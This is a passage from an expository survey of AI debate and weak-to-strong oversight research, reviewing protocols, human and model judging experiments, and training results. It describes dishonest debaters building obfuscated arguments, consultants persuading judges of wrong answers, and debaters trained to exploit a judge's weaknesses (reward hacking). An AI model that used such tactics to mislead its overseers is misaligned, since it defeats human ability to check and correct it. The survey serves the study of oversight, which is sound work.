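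These debaters were search programs that tried out thousands of continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. No language model could argue at a comparable level in 2018. The experiment also used an information gap, since the debaters saw the whole image. Irving and colleagues chose this because existing systems were mostly weaker than people, so they substituted a debater that "knows more" for one that "thinks better". Most later debate experiments made the same substitution.

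### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob needs to know the correct count for each half. If he knows only that the total is wrong, he has to guess which half to challenge. When only one half's count is wrong each time, his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that this kind of situation arises in debates between people. Their debaters argued mainly about physics questions with counterintuitive answers. The researchers had already found ways to block several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a separate copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate went on. (Human debaters can only approximate this, but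 it is easy with a language model.)

They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a fatal error and neither side knows where the error is. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater says it has smaller prime factors and cites a test that can establish this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above X, so it has none. One of these two claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could also factor the number. The honest debater can therefore say only that the argument must contain an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

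Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments worried them more. In those, a dishonest debater could assert a supporting claim that would be true if the answer was right and had about a 50% chance of being true otherwise, then repeat the process. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion. Almost every step the judge checks in this obfuscated argument is correct, so it looks much like an honest argument, in which every step is correct.

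This problem differs from weak debating because even two highly skilled debaters may be unable to find the flaw, and greater skill could also help a dishonest debater hide one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge should trust only arguments in which checking steps at random would reveal an error. Such an argument could be short, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws would overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no such justification. An expert may rightly be 90% sure of something from long experience, without being able to write out an argument that a lay person could check step by step.

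### Two protocols designed to prevent this

In doubly-efficient debate, described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Bob names one step that he believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can't get stuck, because he can go through the whole argument himself. If the reasoning has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, only a little faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human judgements stays constant. The method is "doubly" efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

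People don't always agree, so the paper also covers judgements expressed as probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and says there is a 75% chance that a reader would find a serious flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the researchers ask a group of people, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

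This version needs more human judgements when the final answer is more sensitive to small shifts in opinion. If the probability attached to each judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kε, where K measures the sensitivity of the whole argument. The number of judgements grows with K², so a few are enough to check a very long argument when K is small. But K can be as large as T, and the method saves effort only when K is well below the square root of T. The honest debater is then guaranteed to win at least three times in five, and repeating the debate can widen that margin.

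The drawback is that a complete argument that people could check has to exist, and Alice has to write it out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this human-readable version may be far too long for a model to produce, even if the model's own reasoning is short. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that proofs of this type treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of step, the protocol will reproduce their mistake.

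*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to narrowing a dispute step by step, but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could say that each of the two claims has a 50% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which is false either, so she can't show that he is wrong, and Bob wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

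The paper has two main results. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if she can find a stable way to break her claim into smaller ones, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the main one.

To see why stability matters, suppose Alice's argument has 100 independent steps, all correct and all necessary. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%, so Alice would lose even though she is right. She would have little to object to at any single step, because 99% is so close to the truth. If her argument instead rested on 100 pieces of evidence and still held without any 20 of them, Bob's small doubts would do no harm.

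The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should anyway be suspicious of an argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. It is unclear how many useful answers the protocol would reject, and the theory is still changing. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how an earlier draft defined stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since studied the condition further and identified it with fractional block sensitivity, an existing measure in complexity theory.

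These proofs show that an honest debater with limited computing power can have a winning strategy. Experiments are needed to test whether a particular language model has learned such a strategy and whether people can judge its debates.

### Written arguments that didn't help readers

The first experiments with ordinary text used human writers. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelancers to read stories from a draft of the QuALITY reading benchmark. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each wrote up to 500 characters and selected one to three short extracts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

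The judges were 194 people recruited online, who had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story during that time. Some saw only the story, some also saw the extracts, and some saw the extracts and the arguments. On about half of the questions (those with the most tempting wrong answers), accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the extracts and arguments. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. The other questions showed the same pattern.

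Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was partly to blame, since the writers never responded to each other. They also found that almost a quarter of the judges they surveyed had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), added a round of rebuttals written by ten freelancers. It also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 people from a pilot, who had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain if unsure. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments still made no significant difference when the researchers changed the scoring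 to discourage guessing.

The debates may well have failed because the judges didn't need much help. They could look at the story themselves, and they already had the most relevant passages in the extracts. Poor writing seems a less likely cause, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for the correct answer higher than those for the wrong one.

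### Skilled debaters and the first consultants

Michael and colleagues changed several of these conditions in 2023. They hid the story from the judge, let the judge ask questions, and continued each debate for as many rounds as the judge wanted, so a debater who lied always risked another rebuttal. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges.

The judge gave a probability for each answer and earned a score of:

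log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is immediately certain of the correct answer scores 0. One who gives it 50% at the start and then stops gets −1, and one who gives it only 10% gets about −3.3. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real beliefs, and the small penalty for each extra round discourages them from asking for so many quotations that they read the whole story.

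Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy to measure what an opponent adds. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, which kept the total amount of text equal. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the consultant is deliberately dishonest half the time.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
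| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy was statistically significant, but only narrowly (p = 0.04). Judges also needed fewer rounds to decide, averaging 2.7 compared with 4 for consultancy. The highest accuracy they could have reached was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

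Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the consultant lies. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If consultants had lied in only one session in ten and judges had behaved the same way, consultancy would have scored about 85%, roughly the same as debate. An opponent is therefore most useful when the expert often lies, or when the few lies occur in the cases that matter most.

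Obfuscated arguments weren't a significant problem in these debates. But the debaters typically settled a question by revealing just 3.5% of the story, so the evidence for most questions must have been fairly short. The problem Barnes and Christiano described arises when the honest side has no such short evidence to point to.

### Was GPT-4 too weak to debate?

GPT-4 was a weaker debater than people were. It quoted less than half as much new evidence per round, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges rated its responses to the opponent's arguments at 1.6 out of 5, against 2.5 for people. These results support the idea that debate works only above a minimum level of skill, and that GPT-4 was below it.

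The mistakes in human debates support the same conclusion. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a better debater might have found. But that is only about 11 debates, and a better dishonest debater might also have told a more convincing lie.

The earlier failures don't fit this explanation so well. The arguments that didn't help Parrish's judges came from competent human writers, so skill alone isn't enough. The studies also measured different things. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with the same extracts on their own, whereas Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and had no group that saw quotations alone. Some of the benefit in the later study may therefore have come from the quotations. GPT-4's debates did help judges in one sense, since most judges started close to 50% and they ended up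 right 78% of the time. But the debates didn't beat a GPT-4 consultant, and they didn't make judges' stated probabilities useful. A judge who had said 50% and stopped immediately would have got a better score on average.

The tie could also have arisen because GPT-4 lied poorly. Judges were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because GPT-4 was trained to be helpful and honest. If a consultant's lies are easy to spot, consultancy looks safer than it is, and an opposing debater has little to add. On this account, the experiment could show the value of an opponent only if the model were better at both deception and debate.

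Chance may also explain the result. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 12 points in either direction, so the results can't rule out an advantage nearly as large as the one human debaters produced. The six-point difference between human and GPT-4 debates wasn't significant either. The researchers also collected the data unevenly, adding consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, several months after the human debates began. The group of participants changed over that time.

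A minimum skill requirement is still a reasonable explanation for part of the result, but this experiment can't separate it from inadequate prompting, poor lying or a small sample. A better test would keep the format fixed and train the same model to argue more effectively. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later did this, with more encouraging results.

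## Do judges become more accurate as debaters become stronger?

The 2023 experiments left open whether GPT-4's debates failed because GPT-4 argued poorly. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested this by showing the same judge debates by models of many skill levels, and found that the judge's accuracy rose strongly with the debaters' skill. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues ran a similar test on a wider range of tasks and found a smaller rise, which appeared mostly on questions where the judge couldn't read the source text.

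Higher accuracy with stronger debaters is only part of the case for debate, because judges should also be more accurate with debate than without it. Suppose a judge gets 70 questions out of 100 right alone, 60 after debates between weak models, and 66 after debates between strong models. Stronger debaters raise its accuracy by six points, but it is still less accurate than it was alone. If a less capable judge gets 50 alone and 55 after reading the same strong debates, debate has helped it, even though it remains less accurate than the first judge.

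Debate needs good results on three separate measures if it is to be used on models more capable than people. Judges should become more accurate as debaters become stronger, this should hold even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters, and judges should be more accurate with debate than without it.

### Twenty debaters and one judge

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY benchmark. They kept only those that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time but fewer than half answered correctly in 45 seconds. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The judge saw the arguments but not the story.

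Debaters could quote the story, and a program checked whether the quoted words appeared in it. The judge was told to trust only quotations that passed this check. Debaters could therefore still quote misleadingly, but they couldn't pass off an invented quotation as verified.

The table gives judges' accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater or consultant.

| | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
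| Answering alone, without the story | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Reading the story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from earlier work on the benchmark, and Khan and colleagues expect the true figure to be higher because they kept the clearest questions. The 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Letting them question the debaters between rounds did not change their accuracy. The judges also had a good sense of when they might be wrong. Keeping only the debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

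These results differ sharply from those of 2023, when GPT-4's debates did no better than a GPT-4 consultant. The first pilot study, in which people judged debates by an older version of GPT-4 with no special optimisation, suggests that the newer model doesn't fully explain the difference. Across all the pilots, judges of debates scored between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that compared them. GPT-4 was apparently capable of useful debates on this task, so prompts, format or chance probably contributed to the earlier failure.

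To test the effect of skill, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They varied each model's skill mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of an argument (up to 32) and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade a judge. Some debaters instead revised their arguments after reading a critique, which helped less.

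The debaters then played a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each faced four opponents and argued both sides of every question, so no debater gained from being assigned the easier answers. Khan and colleagues used the results to fit Elo ratings. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions and measured how often the judge was right. The judge was markedly more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

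### How persuasion could favour the truth

It isn't obvious why stronger debaters should make judges more accurate, because a more persuasive model is also better at defending falsehoods. When a model debates a copy of itself, an improvement that helps both sides equally doesn't make the judge more accurate.

Khan and colleagues examined this by giving each model two further ratings, one for when it argues for the correct answer (C) and one for when it argues for the wrong answer (W). The usual Elo formula then predicts the judge's accuracy in a debate between two copies of the model:

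accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − C) / 400))

If a model's rating is 100 points higher when it argues for the correct answer than when it argues for an incorrect one, the judge should be right about 64% of the time. If a better model gains 300 points in both roles, the gap is still 100 points and accuracy stays at 64%. If it instead gains 300 points when arguing for the correct answer and 200 when arguing for an incorrect one, the gap grows to 200 points and accuracy rises to about 76%.

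Khan and colleagues found the second pattern. Improvements in persuasiveness tended to help the correct side more than the incorrect side, so the advantage of arguing for the truth grew with a model's overall rating. This fits the hope behind the original debate proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Quotations probably explain much of the gain in accuracy. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. When Khan and colleagues showed the judge only the quotations, accuracy went up. Accuracy was lowest when the judge saw arguments without quotations. So in this task, the judge benefited mainly from seeing the right passages, and the arguments gave the dishonest side a chance to explain those passages away.

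Rebuttals seem to have mattered little. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and extending debates to six rounds didn't help. GPT-3.5-Turbo became a noticeably worse judge after the second round. Debate theory relies on rebuttals, so the lack of benefit from longer debates is a reason to doubt that rebuttals caused the gains.

Another possible cause is honesty training, which may have made GPT-4 bad at lying in 2023. The models sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, which made judging trivial. Khan and colleagues adjusted their prompts to reduce this and chose questions with plausible wrong answers, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

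The gains also depended on which model selected the arguments. In the tournament, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the most persuasive arguments and judged the debates. When a different version of GPT-4 selected the arguments, the link between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy weakened.

### Persuasion without an opponent

In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as best-of-N sampling made consultants more persuasive, because the sampling improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at defending correct answers, so they had more room to improve at deception.

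A consultant also has no opponent whose gains in persuasiveness could offset its own. A consultant that always convinced the judge would bring the judge's accuracy down to 50%.

This contrast is harder to explain away than the upward trend alone. If honesty training alone made models bad at lying, selecting for persuasiveness should not have made the dishonest consultants so much more effective. The task, models and optimisation method were the same, and the main difference was the opponent. But the size of the contrast depends on how often consultants lie, as it did in 2023.

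### Why people still misjudged some debates

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all 161 of these transcripts and recorded one or more causes for each mistake.

The debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the misjudged debates, often leaving out a passage from the story that would have settled the question. It hadn't properly answered its opponent in 26%, and the judge had misread something or missed key evidence in 25%. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, which happened in 74% of mistakes.

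If weak arguments from the honest side cause most mistakes, better debaters should make human judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this in a small experiment that replaced their best debater, rated 141, with two weaker ones, a version of Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). Human judges were less accurate with both than they had been with GPT-4 models.

The experiment suggests that judges are more accurate with stronger debaters, but not that accuracy rises steadily with debater strength. Accuracy was very similar with the two weaker debaters, although their ratings were 139 points apart, more than twice the gap between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Those ratings came from model judges, and people are evidently persuaded by different things. The researchers also used new questions for this experiment, so some of the drop in accuracy could be due to harder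 questions.

### Nine tasks instead of one

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether these results extend beyond stories. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each:

- In three tasks, the debaters could read an article or explanation that the judge couldn't see. These used QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles called BoolQ, and a version of the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA in which debaters saw an expert's explanation.
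- In five tasks, nothing was hidden. They covered general exam questions, graduate-level science, school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions.
- One task used college-level questions with images, which everyone could see.

The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both debaters and tested four judges. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline. The table compares debate with a more demanding baseline, the judge's answer without help.

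| Judge | Article hidden from judge | Text questions, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse than alone |

The small gain for GPT-3.5 was only just significant (p = 0.037). On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference. When an article was available, debate conveyed some of its information, but every judge did best by reading the article directly.

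The tests of debater skill compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without best-of-4 sampling. They wrote only opening arguments, which Gemini 1.5 Pro judged. All five were more persuasive when assigned the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden article, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were higher-rated, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer seemed to grow slightly with debater rating. On the other tasks, the debaters had similar ratings and the judge's accuracy barely changed.

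Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge that can't see the article has to rely on the debaters. When nothing is hidden, the judge can use its own knowledge, so the quality of the debate matters less.

Best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's persuasiveness rating but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy, so the two need to be measured separately. This result would be expected if both sides gained equally. The researchers call it a mildly negative sign, because picking the most persuasive of several arguments is meant to imitate the effect of training. Still, choosing among four opening arguments is much weaker optimisation than choosing among as many as 32 in each of three rounds.

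They also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. Twelve came from the formal logic task, and in eleven of these the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the objection. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. Half of these were misjudged because of an ambiguity in the question, and only two because of obviously poor debating by the honest side.

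This helps to explain why stronger debaters mattered so much more for the stories. A better debater can find a decisive passage that a weaker one overlooked, but finding an error again won't help if a debater has already identified it and the judge still gets the logic wrong. A more skilled debater might explain the error more clearly, but that can only help so much if the judge can't follow the reasoning.

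### The judge was as capable as the best debater

The main trend in each study came from a judge that was the same model as the strongest debater. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo in both roles, and Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The debaters therefore ranged from models far less capable than the judge, such as Gemma 7B, to the judge's equal. Debaters that could see a text hidden from the judge had more information, but no debater was more skilled than the judge.

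The trends are therefore weak evidence about debate when the debaters are more skilled than the judge. The flat results on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge are also less discouraging, because no debater could do those tasks better than the judge.

Results with weaker judges are more relevant. Khan and colleagues reran the debates with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, and accuracy still rose with the debaters' skill. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges at every level of debater skill, and debate's lead over consultancy grew as the judge became more capable. The judges still couldn't see the text, so the experiment combined an information gap with a skill gap.

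Kenton and colleagues repeated their ratings with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge and found a roughly similar pattern across their tasks. In some of the debates, nothing was hidden from the judge, but the debater, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was more capable. These debates are the closest either study came to testing stronger debaters across a skill gap, and they showed at most a modest benefit.

Debate fared worse in a simpler test of a skill gap, which Khan and colleagues describe in an appendix. GPT-4 debated exam questions in front of Claude 2, with nothing hidden from the judge. Claude 2 did no better than it had alone, and the researchers suspected that it wasn't good enough at weighing arguments. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than simpler ways of using one model. On GPQA's very difficult science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to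 argue persuasively. Both the judge and the debaters may therefore have been too weak for these tasks, and the researchers recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

### When judges improve but debaters don't

Engels and colleagues varied the models in both roles. In their debate game, the judge wins by choosing the correct answer, and the debaters' side wins otherwise. In the main results, which came from questions about common misconceptions, models became better judges as their general ability increased, but their debater ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and formal logic, while on BoolQ neither rating changed much.

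Engels and colleagues consider the debaters' flat rating promising because it means that more capable debaters didn't mislead judges more often. But it also means that they didn't make judges more accurate. If the trend that Khan and colleagues found had appeared here, the debaters' rating should have fallen as their ability rose, since better debates would have helped the judge win more often. Engels and colleagues say they expected a flat rating because debate is adversarial, so an improvement on one side is offset by an improvement on the other.

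Their results therefore suggest that the choice of judge matters more than the choice of debater, which is a problem when the judge is supposed to be the weaker party. The researchers used the fitted ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for their other three games.

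Debate's large apparent advantage over the alternatives is misleading, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a player acting at random almost never wins the other games. On this estimate, a judge 400 points behind would do barely better than guessing. The estimate rests on straight lines fitted to a simple version of debate, so the exact number deserves little weight, but it does not support the idea that debate works however large the gap is.

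### A critic with nothing to hide

By 2026, models were strong enough that experiments with a skill gap were worth trying again. Elasky and colleagues let judges see the whole problem and had a model defend its own solution, while a critic, a copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. They compared this with a version of consultancy in which the model defends its solution without a critic. Neither setup required a model to defend an answer it would have rejected, which makes this baseline fairer than the usual consultancy.

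The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything scores badly on it, even if most solutions are correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
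| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The programming results show that a wider gap doesn't guarantee a bigger benefit. The pair with the largest gap, 13.2 points, gained nothing. A pair with a gap of 8.5 points gained a lot, although it gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. That pair was also the most capable of the three.

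Elasky and colleagues found that debate needed both a critic who was better than the judge and a judge who checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges became much less likely to check the solution themselves once a critic had spoken, and they treated the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. In the successful pairs, the critic offered something the judge could verify, such as an input that made the program fail, and the judge verified it.

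Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. With debate, they approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more correct ones. This matters if the judge's verdicts are used to train a model, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning.

Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. One independent critique produced almost all of the benefit, so the method looks more like the critique experiments of 2022 and 2024 than the long exchanges of debate theory. The results are better evidence about a skill gap than those from the hidden-text experiments, and they are more positive than those from the failed attempts with GPT-4 and Claude 2. But they don't isolate the effect of a stronger debater, because the judge changed along with the debater in every pair.

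### People and models as judges

Two later studies tested debate on people who began with mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate between AI systems and fell by 1.3 points after consultancy. With debate, model judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

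In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text, and each wrote three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, then judge a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

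Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of several judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy after debate reached 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker than these numbers suggest. Random changes of mind would have raised the debate group's score, which started below the 50% expected from guessing, but not the consultancy group's, which started at about 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 90 and 80 people, which are small enough that the nine-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance. For the same reason, 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing. Debate probably corrected some false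 beliefs, but these judges were still far from dependable.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models. The table shows how accurate some of those models were when they hadn't been told to adopt a particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
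| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had little to add. The smallest judge in the table had the most to gain from debate, but its accuracy ended up near chance. Gemma 7B had a similar problem in 2024. Debaters had become much more capable since then, but this didn't help a judge that couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

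People also know much less than Claude Opus 4.5 about these topics, yet they improved. A small model is therefore a poor substitute for a person in these experiments, even if both know much less than the debater. But neither study varied the strength of the debaters, so the evidence that people judge more accurately when debaters improve still comes mainly from the small 2024 comparison of GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models.

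### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of several arguments is only a stand-in for training models on the judge's verdicts. Training could make debaters much more persuasive than such selection does, and could also teach them tricks that work on a particular judge.

Radhakrishnan made an early attempt in *Anthropic fall 2023 debate progress update*, using reinforcement learning to train debaters on QuALITY. The debates had only one turn and no human judges. Kenton and colleagues call the results promising but report a weaker effect of debaters' skill in their own experiments. But Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, which could have raised accuracy even if the debaters had not improved.

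In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained a model by having it debate itself, and judges became more accurate. Self-play training is closer to the original debate proposal than best-of-N sampling is, and the result also supports the conclusion that optimising debaters to win can help a judge find the truth.

More recent training experiments have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Accuracy can therefore rise on average while debaters learn to exploit the judge, and it may not keep rising if training continues.

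*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model's judgement replaces a person's. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the judge instead of doing the task well. Carro and colleagues trained one player to propose a solution and answer criticism from another before a judge gave its verdict. They describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. An opponent can apparently make a judge harder to exploit, although the debaters trained by Wells and colleagues still found ways to do it.

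## How do weak-to-strong results change with the size of the strong model?

Unlike debate, weak-to-strong training leaves the overseer's mistakes uncorrected and tests whether a stronger model can learn the task anyway. Burns and colleagues ran the original experiments at OpenAI with many pairs of models, varying the size of the strong model. Larger models made better use of flawed labels on language tasks but worse use of them on chess puzzles. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, models of every size stayed close to their supervisor's level.

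### Three training runs

Each experiment involves three rounds of fine-tuning:

- The weak supervisor is a small model that researchers fine-tune on correct labels. It then labels a new set of examples and makes many mistakes.
- The strong student is a larger model that researchers fine-tune on the supervisor's labels.
- The strong ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its score shows what the larger model can do with good supervision.

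All three models take the same test, and the researchers score them against ground truth. They then calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

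PGR can fall even as students become more accurate. Suppose the same supervisor trains an even larger model, which scores 76% and has a ceiling of 100%. This student is slightly more accurate than the previous one, but it has covered only 16 of the 40 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.4. A falling PGR means that a growing share of what the model could do goes unused. PGR is also unreliable when the gap is small. If the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, one point of random error changes the PGR by 0.5.

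### Why a student might surpass its supervisor

It isn't obvious that a student should surpass its supervisor, because training rewards matching the supervisor's labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted those labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of 0.

Burns and colleagues expected better because a large pretrained model already knows a lot about many tasks, so the labels may only need to indicate which task the researchers want. For example, suppose a weak supervisor sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, but takes sarcastic praise literally. A large model that already understands sarcasm may learn "favourable or not" more easily than the same rule with an exception for sarcasm.

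EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, describes this in terms of probability. The labels fit the supervisor's flawed rule better than the true one, but the student starts out leaning more towards the true one. The outcome depends on whether this leaning outweighs the better fit. Mistakes that follow a simple pattern are especially dangerous because a student can easily learn the pattern.

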